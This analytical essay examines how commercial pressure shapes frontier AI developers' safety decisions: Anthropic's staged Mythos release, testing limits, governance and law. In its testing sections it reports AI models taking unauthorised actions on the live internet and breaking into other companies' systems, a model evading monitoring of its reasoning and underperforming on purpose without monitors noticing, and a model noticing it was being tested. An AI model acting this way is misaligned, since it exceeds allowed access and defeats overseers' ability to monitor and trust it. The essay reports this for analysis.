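Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview by choosing who could use it. The company announced on 7 April 2026 that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anyone with the model could have used it to break into computers, so Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would fix the flaws.

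Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a limited release of its Mythos model. Access went to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before putting any model like Mythos on general sale.

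On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer "have yet to develop". One week later, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

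The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they don't flatly contradict each other. On 2 June, Anthropic lacked safeguards precise enough to let the public use the model's cybersecurity skills safely. Fable 5 used a cruder solution, in which separate programs called classifiers looked for requests in dangerous areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and in most cases passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Customers got the rest of the model's abilities, and approved organisations could use Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. Still, Anthropic's safeguards are unlikely to have improved greatly in one week, so the earlier announcement probably made a release seem further off than it was.

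After the launch, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models. Anthropic had to withdraw them for a time before announcing their return.

#### Was the model as dangerous as Anthropic said?

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden", because outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got similar scores on many tests and that its release had not led to catastrophe.

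Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. The two models had looked similar because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and because some tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

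Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools.

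This result supports the restriction more strongly than it first appears to. Attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mostly need to find and repair them. If Mythos helped more with exploitation, a general release in April would have helped attackers more than defenders. Defenders gained something too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from checking false alarms. Willison, an independent software developer who had no access to the model, thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

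#### What the restriction cost

The public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 averaged about $127 million a day. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised that by 10 percent, the wait cost about $800 million in revenue, or $680 million in gross profit at an 85 percent margin. The 10 percent is only a guess, and a shortage of chips makes the true cost smaller, because if every chip is already serving paying customers, a new model mostly replaces sales of an old one. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic included it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charged extra until it had more capacity (MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026)).

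The free credits cost Anthropic less than the headline figure. If the prices had the same 85 percent margin, serving $100 million of use would cost about $15 million.

The wait also used up part of Anthropic's lead. In June, the company expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If Astra counts as the first such rival on general sale, it arrived only 149 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the restriction was in place for 63 of those days.

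Anthropic got several commercial benefits in return. Its own researchers could use the model, but competitors couldn't buy access and so couldn't distil it. Several of the company's investors and suppliers were launch partners and could try the model first. Announcing a product too dangerous to sell was also memorable advertising. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* notes that the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Fable 5 then went on sale at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 40 percent of the Mythos Preview price.

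These benefits don't show that the safety reason was a pretext. The OpenBSD flaw was real, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models. But the benefits make the restriction weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if caution were purely a sacrifice. Anthropic had a clear lead, few spare chips and a good deal of publicity to gain, so it gave up fairly little by waiting nine weeks.

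### Do tests stop a release that has to earn money?

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months of testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

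Computers can now run in a day safety tests that took people weeks in 2022, but people still need time to think of new tests. Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it repeated its main tests every three months. That schedule pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing well, so in October 2024 the company changed the interval to six months.

Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its framework, which said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to make sure that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions, at a time when it would be losing customers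 to the rival.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

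The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Other developers would carry on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that it was always free to revise the policy. Critics answer that people had understood the old promise to be unconditional, and that some had trusted the company or joined it for that reason. The promise was also meant specifically for times when keeping it would be expensive.

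Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has good safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither situation obviously applied in late 2026, when three companies had models of similar quality. The promise therefore takes effect mainly when a delay would lose Anthropic few sales. Anthropic remains free to pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so.

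Anthropic's chief executive and a safety official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on releasing a model. If they justify a release mainly by arguing that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it, which is a meaningful check, though an internal one.

Several companies have also published safety reports after the product went on sale. OpenAI launched its research agent, Deep Research, in February 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. Google took about three weeks to publish a first, short report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report and published one six weeks later. If a model were the leading product for as long as GPT-5 was, six weeks would be a third of that time. When a report is late, customers and outside experts can't check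 the safety tests before people start to depend on the model, though the delay does not prove that the company skipped the tests.

#### Releases that developers delayed or restricted

There is also good evidence that tests can stop work that would have made money. The clearest case is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, only about two months after the company paused training for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's Mia Glaese as saying in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI had also initially limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model, to selected defenders (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only*).

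Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents, and some of it was still paused at the end of August. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped work on most new features. It made these changes during its fastest growth, which shows that it cared about more than the next quarter's revenue.

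Most of these decisions concerned cybersecurity, where a failure can quickly drive customers away, and many came after something had gone wrong. The evidence is more limited for risks that would not hurt sales soon.

In safety tests, OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes could. OpenAI published this finding on the day it released the model and promised to keep investigating. It had reasons to go ahead, since Astra broke rules less often than the older model in other tests. But OpenAI's framework set no threshold for how bad the finding would have to be to delay a release.

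### What tests can miss

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In September 2025 Anthropic published examples of Claude Sonnet 4.5 saying it thought it was in a test, which makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring. A model can also mistake a real setting for a test. In the July 2026 incidents, testers had told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. When the models saw signs that they had reached the real internet, they may have explained the signs away and continued attacks they believed were part of the exercise.

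Capability tests can also miss a dangerous ability if a model does badly on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. There is no sign that it does this without being told to. A later model that did could score below a threshold despite having the dangerous ability.

Tests also become too easy. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws. At Anthropic, models had mastered most of the tests for automated research by early 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its junior researchers.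 Those employees know the work well, but 16 opinions are a weak basis for a threshold that might delay their own company's product. Anthropic (2026) conceded that such judgments were more subjective than it would like.

Rare faults are hard to catch before release simply because customers use a model so much more than testers do. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Suppose that a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. The chance that it happens at least once in 54,000 tasks is:

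1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^54,000 = about 42%

So a test of that size would probably miss the fault. If customers then gave the model ten million tasks a day, the fault would appear about 100 times a day. Releasing a model to a small group first helps, because the group can find some of these faults while few people are exposed to them. Outside tests after the launch can also find serious problems. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, already available to approved organisations, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in July 2026.

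Internal use gets less outside scrutiny. A customer who sees a model delete the wrong files can complain in public, while an employee may only be able to report it to a manager. Employees also use the newest model, which often runs with fewer restrictions and with access to the code used to train its successor. A developer that uses its best model only internally for six months gains time to test it before release, but during that time it relies on its own checks.

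## Should a safety-minded developer finance itself this way?

Anthropic's founders thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they started a company that builds it and sells it. The case for doing this has five premises:

1. Important safety research needs access to frontier models.
2. Building frontier models takes revenue on a commercial scale.
3. Other developers will build them anyway.
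4. A careful developer at the frontier improves what rivals do, what governments do, or how things turn out.
5. These gains are larger than the harm of speeding up the whole field.

The list is a reconstruction, but Anthropic has defended most of it in public. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for research on frontier models and acknowledges a "difficult trade-off" between that research and hastening dangerous technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that it can build carefully and succeed commercially, and the others start to compete on safety.

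The argument could hold without the first premise, since a careful developer might improve the industry without doing any research, but it needs the other four. If each of those has an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| Safety research needs frontier models | Which findings outsiders can reproduce on weaker or open-weight models |
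| Frontier models need revenue | What the models cost, and what governments, donors and patient investors offer |
| Others will build them anyway | What rivals did when one developer held back |
| A careful developer improves things | Whether rivals copied its practices, and whether its own models and priorities held up |
| The gains exceed the harm | How much it made rivals hurry |

The first four premises are empirical, and so is most of the fifth. But the fifth also depends on how much risk of catastrophe people should accept in exchange for benefits such as earlier cures for disease, and no measurement can settle that.

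### Does safety research need frontier models?

In 2023, Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to study how methods that work today change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be dangerous, only experiments on large models can prove it.

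Events have since supported the first reason. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other companies' computers, which a model can't do unless it is good at hacking.

One objection to this approach is that safety researchers can study models they didn't build. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety, said in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that his group uses the leading open-weight models. One such model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by about half a year in cybersecurity skills. Researchers can use it to study most of the problems of last spring's frontier models, but not to warn about the model a company is about to release. Building frontier models therefore gives safety researchers roughly a half-year head start, which matters more the faster the field moves.

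Relying on open-weight models also has a drawback, because someone has to publish them and, as Bengio pointed out in the same talk, anyone who downloads one can remove its safety features.

Outsiders can also study unreleased models with the developer's permission, as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute do. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the public needs independent checks because a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. But Anthropic could decide how much of METR's evidence was published, and an outside tester can't change how a company trains its next model. Anthropic similarly wrote in 2023 that safety research wasn't enough without an organisation able to put the results into real systems quickly. So the first premise holds up well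 for research on training methods, but less well for research that measures what a finished model does.

### Could somebody else pay?

In *Core views*, Anthropic argued that AI had plenty of room to grow because training a system still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. The comparison also suggests that governments could have paid for the training. Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2023 was $433 million, while the collider cost about $5 billion to build. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending twice the collider's cost on compute every quarter.

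Public money for safety-minded developers has been tiny by comparison. Bengio (2026) reports in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every two days that summer. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. It is also trying to build a different kind of AI that is safe by design, and it might not need to match the frontier companies' budgets to do so. Critics doubt that the design would work as well in practice as in theory, and fear it would arrive too late to matter.

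SSI's $7 billion shows that private investors will sometimes wait years for a product. A rich government could also afford a frontier developer, since the United States spends about $25 billion a year on NASA. The second premise is therefore a prediction that nobody else will choose to pay, and so far it has been right.

But it was much less true when Anthropic started, and the funding loop helped make it true. Each time a developer spends its sales revenue on a larger training run, it raises the cost of staying at the frontier for everyone, including any developer that would have preferred to rely on grants.

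### Would others build them anyway?

The closest thing to an experiment came in 2022, when Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. The commercial race began without Anthropic when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so holding Claude back had delayed the race by a few months at most. Anthropic started deploying Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

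That supports the premise for a company acting alone, but it doesn't show that the others would carry on if all of them could stop together. Suppose each of three companies would stop if the other two did, but none will stop alone. Each correctly believes that its rivals would continue if it stopped, and all three continue because of that belief, although none of them wants to.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading American companies are in a position like this. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called for a slowdown in September (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Responding this way required no sacrifice from them, however, and Chinese developers had made no such offer. Bengio recalls the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

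Bengio also rejects the claim that it matters who wins. He writes that no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely. If he is right, beating a less careful rival achieves little, even if the rival would certainly have gone ahead.

### Does a careful developer make the others more careful?

Anthropic published its first safety policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within eight months. But governments and outside researchers were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for its rivals adopting them. Developers can also follow each other in weakening their policies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened theirs with competitors in mind.

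A careful developer should also have fewer accidents. The record is short, and it is not very encouraging because models from both Anthropic and OpenAI gained unauthorised access to real systems in 2026. Benton thinks Anthropic's incidents were less severe than the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but that this was partly luck.

#### Does success change the developer?

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, objected in his reading notes on *Core views* that Anthropic did not discuss incentives. He wrote that its founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a company that expected to resist them should explain how.

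Anthropic's conduct has changed in the way he feared. In 2023, it said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had also held Claude back until public models had nearly caught up. In 2026, it sold the strongest models on the market and, as Karpf notes, told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

Beliefs inside the company seem to have changed much less. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If that is accurate, the need to serve customers and pay for chips can shift a company's priorities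 without anyone in it becoming less worried.

In *Core views*, Anthropic promised to sound the alarm if AI safety turned out to be very hard or impossible, and said it might then try to direct effort towards halting AI progress. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. Solving alignment here means ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as its developers intend. That same month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. So Anthropic did sound the alarm, but Nolan writes that both it and OpenAI were reportedly working on more powerful models at the time, though they had paused some training over the summer.

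### Is the gain worth the extra speed?

A made-up example shows what the last premise requires. Suppose that whoever first builds a very powerful system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, or 12 percent if it is the careful developer. If the careful developer joins the field and has a one in three chance of being first, the overall risk falls to:

⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 12% = 17.3%

A careful developer's entry lowers risk by 2.7 percentage points, before counting the haste that another competitor causes. Joining is still worthwhile if that haste adds 2 points to every developer's risk, but not if it adds 3. The gain would be larger if the careful developer also persuaded rivals to adopt better practices. If that lowered the rivals' risk by 3 points, haste could add up to 4.7 points to every developer's risk without leaving the world worse off.

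Nobody knows the real values. In Gan's race model, a third lab adds 22 points to the risk, far more than any gain in this example, but that result depends on an assumed speed. It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic has sped up other labs. OpenAI has matched Anthropic's prices and timed launches to coincide with Anthropic's, but it was already racing Google and would presumably have continued.

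Safety research can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly as a safety method, and it also turned erratic text generators into assistants that people would pay for. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people disputed whether this had "really" been safety research, but maintained that it was, since later safety methods built on it. Both sides can be right, because a method that makes a model do what people ask makes it both safer and easier to sell.

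A developer could try to limit the harm by staying slightly behind the frontier, where it could still do most research without pushing rivals to move faster. Anthropic's early handling of Claude was close to this. This approach is hard to fund, because a developer with close rivals has to sell models that are nearly the best it has. A careful developer that needs more revenue will therefore find it harder to avoid speeding up the field.

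### The argument for gradual release

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI made a different argument, which doesn't require any developer to be more careful than the rest. OpenAI expected powerful AI to make the world change much faster, and thought it very hard to plan for AI without experience of using it, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It argued that releasing steadily stronger models would let people find out what the models do, adjust the economy and write regulations "while the stakes are relatively low", whereas keeping everything back until the end might give society only one chance to handle it well. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a critique on the blog Astral Codex Ten, restates the appeal as having "concrete AIs to think about".

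This argument has considerable merit. Schools could not have worked out a policy on AI essays in 2019, because hardly anyone had seen a model write one. Outsiders have also repeatedly found faults in released models that the developers had missed.

But people need time between the steps, and small steps don't guarantee it. Ten releases can have the same step size whether they are spread over ten years or one, but the one-year schedule leaves a tenth as long to respond to each. Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law about current models. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will handle tasks about 100 times as long by the time the law passes. The funding loop encourages small steps because each release brings in money, but it also shortens the time between them.

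Experience with weak models may also mislead developers about strong ones. Anthropic warned in *Core views* that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, because some problems could appear only once a model can deceive people. In that case, even a hundred uneventful releases would be weak evidence that the next one is safe. Gradual release works best for problems that users can see and that grow steadily with a model's ability, such as cheating in schools or automated spam.

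OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if releases started to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious people or accelerating an unsafe race, but it didn't say how it would recognise that point. It also said its cap on investors' returns protected it against the temptation to release something catastrophic, and it gave up that cap two years later. It has kept its basic view for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes a later post in which OpenAI said it expected AGI to arrive through steady improvement and wanted to learn about safety from the systems it already had.

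### Does delay make the eventual jump larger?

OpenAI's 2023 post also argued for building AGI sooner, an argument that *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces. Many people at the company thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is a stock of chips, already running, that developers could switch to a much better method as soon as someone finds it.

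Take Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, and suppose that this continues. If developers find the crucial method three years later than they otherwise would, they will have this many times more compute to use it on:

2.6³ = 17.6

Companies could run almost 18 times as many copies of the new system at once, or use 18 times as much compute to train its successor. Society would have had three more years to prepare, but would then face a much bigger jump. A ban on large training runs could have the same effect if companies kept buying chips during it.

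Companies buy most of these chips because they sell AI or expect to, but the calculation assumes that chips accumulate at the same rate whatever AI companies do. If compute had grown by only 40 percent a year without those sales, developers would have 2.7 times as much after a three-year delay, and most of the overhang would disappear. A developer that sells models to buy more chips is therefore adding to the stockpile that this argument treats as a danger.

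*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticizes Altman for setting out to expand the supply of chips after he had warned about a compute overhang. In 2025, OpenAI secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion, according to a later comment by the same writer. A company can move chips from customers to research within weeks, so even chips in use are available for a sudden jump. This weakens the reply OpenAI could make, that its chips are not sitting idle.

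The argument from overhang has become harder to dismiss since 2023, mainly because developers themselves have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, much of which will arrive even if they slow their research. A slowdown that began now would need a policy for those chips, perhaps a limit on how many a developer may use for one training run. The extra years might still be worth a larger jump in capabilities afterward, if safety researchers used them well.

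OpenAI's position has moved. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says that studying safety empirically can help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. The company's *Built for broad benefit* goes further and favours an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary. Neither position fits easily with the view that an early arrival is safest.

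### Resignations and replies

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023. One would expect this complaint at a company short of chips, since safety research may never earn money. Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

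According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in search of a more cautious company. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should start on its own. He argued that anyone trying to solve safety at that speed should first be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists.

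The researcher who quit Anthropic disputed the third and fifth premises more than the company's sincerity. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that the researcher called the safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, not fake. The researcher also thought agreements between American companies had become more feasible since the attack on Hugging Face, but was less hopeful about preventing a global race.

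Neither company commented immediately. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Hubinger replied in his own name that Coxon was correct about the danger, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". One researcher's resignation alone would be weak evidence about a company with thousands of staff, since people who leave in protest are not typical. It counts for more when a senior colleague who stayed agrees with him about the danger, even though they disagree about whether someone who believes this should keep building AI.

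In October, Bengio asked safety-minded staff at all the frontier companies to leave. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. But he wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He has an interest in their leaving, because he wants some of them to work at LawZero.

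Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had already rejected the idea of an inherent conflict. According to Nolan, they say more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. A month after Bengio's appeal, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the case for taking part. He argued that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so AI shouldn't be treated as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Because many organisations can build powerful AI, he added, how they build it matters enormously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

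Safety staff who consider leaving face the same problem as the companies. If one researcher resigns, the company hires another, who may be less worried, and the next model comes out on time. If several hundred resigned together, the company might have to slow down, but it would also lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous release. Bengio's advice is better if the companies can't easily replace the staff who leave, and if organisations such as LawZero and METR have enough money and access to put them to work.

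## Laws, agreements and company structures that could change the incentives

When safety staff resign, the company they leave has the same reasons to hurry as before. Several remedies try to change those reasons, and they act on different parts of the funding loop:

| Remedy | What it changes | Main examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company structure | Who decides on a release, and whose interests they have to weigh | OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
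| Law | What a developer must do before it sells or uses a model | State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's AI Act |
| Joint slowing | Whether rivals get ahead during a delay | The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, Amodei's plan for Congress |

### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. This made an enormous success less valuable to them, so it should have weakened the temptation to do whatever it took to win. But the cap didn't change the incentives behind everyday decisions. If releasing a model early would have raised an investor's return from 20 to 25 times the investment, the investor would have kept the whole gain.

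In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions before allowing the change. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the foundation can order the company to hold back a model.

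On paper, that committee is a stronger check on a release than the cap was. However, the people who can stop a release are close to the business, and their charity has a financial interest in its success. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it $13 billion.

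### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its prospectus says that directors must also consider the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This duty allows directors to delay a profitable model but doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so someone else harmed by a reckless release could not sue for breach of this duty.

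The voting rights matter more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale. Anthropic describes them in the prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing |
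| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of all votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial interest in the company. In the original design, the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It was also entitled to advance notice of some major board decisions. Its shares pay nothing, so unlike OpenAI's foundation, it doesn't gain when the company's value rises.

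The founders' single Class F share also has no economic rights. On general matters, all other stockholders together have 49.9 percent of the vote, so they would lose even if they all voted the same way. According to Lichtenberg, the founders keep this power until fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic until then, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

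### Would these structures protect a costly delay?

Anthropic's structure protects a delay in releasing a model much better when the founders want the delay than when they oppose it. Shareholders can't vote the founders out for holding back a model. But if the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees would have to act through the directors they had chosen, and the founders and employees might then oppose them together.

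Holding the votes doesn't give anyone control of the share price, either. At its listing, investors valued Anthropic at 22 times its annualised revenue. If a delay made them expect $5 billion less annual revenue and they kept to the same multiple, the company would lose $110 billion in value. Employees' stock would fall, and Anthropic would have to sell a larger share of the company to raise the same amount, while its compute bills would still be due on schedule. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (Irish Times, 2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience.

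Anthropic tested investors' patience on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, when Amodei announced that its next round of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work was not far enough along. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety and security. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

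The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, to $98.85, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors didn't panic. Anthropic could also afford the delay, during which it kept selling its existing models. If it had earned no gross profit for six weeks, it would have lost about $7 billion, or 3 percent of the cash and credit it had after the listing.

The delay went further than the prospectus had suggested. In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would do the rest of its pacing only if the whole industry did the same. Anthropic was able to change its position within five weeks because it had plenty of money and founders who can't lose a vote. It could reverse that change just as quickly, since Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments.

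### What the law requires at each stage

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest EU duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

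| Stage | California's SB 53 | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Little, unless the company also puts the model on the EU market |
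| Release | Publish a report on the model and its risks | Test the model, reduce its risks and document both |
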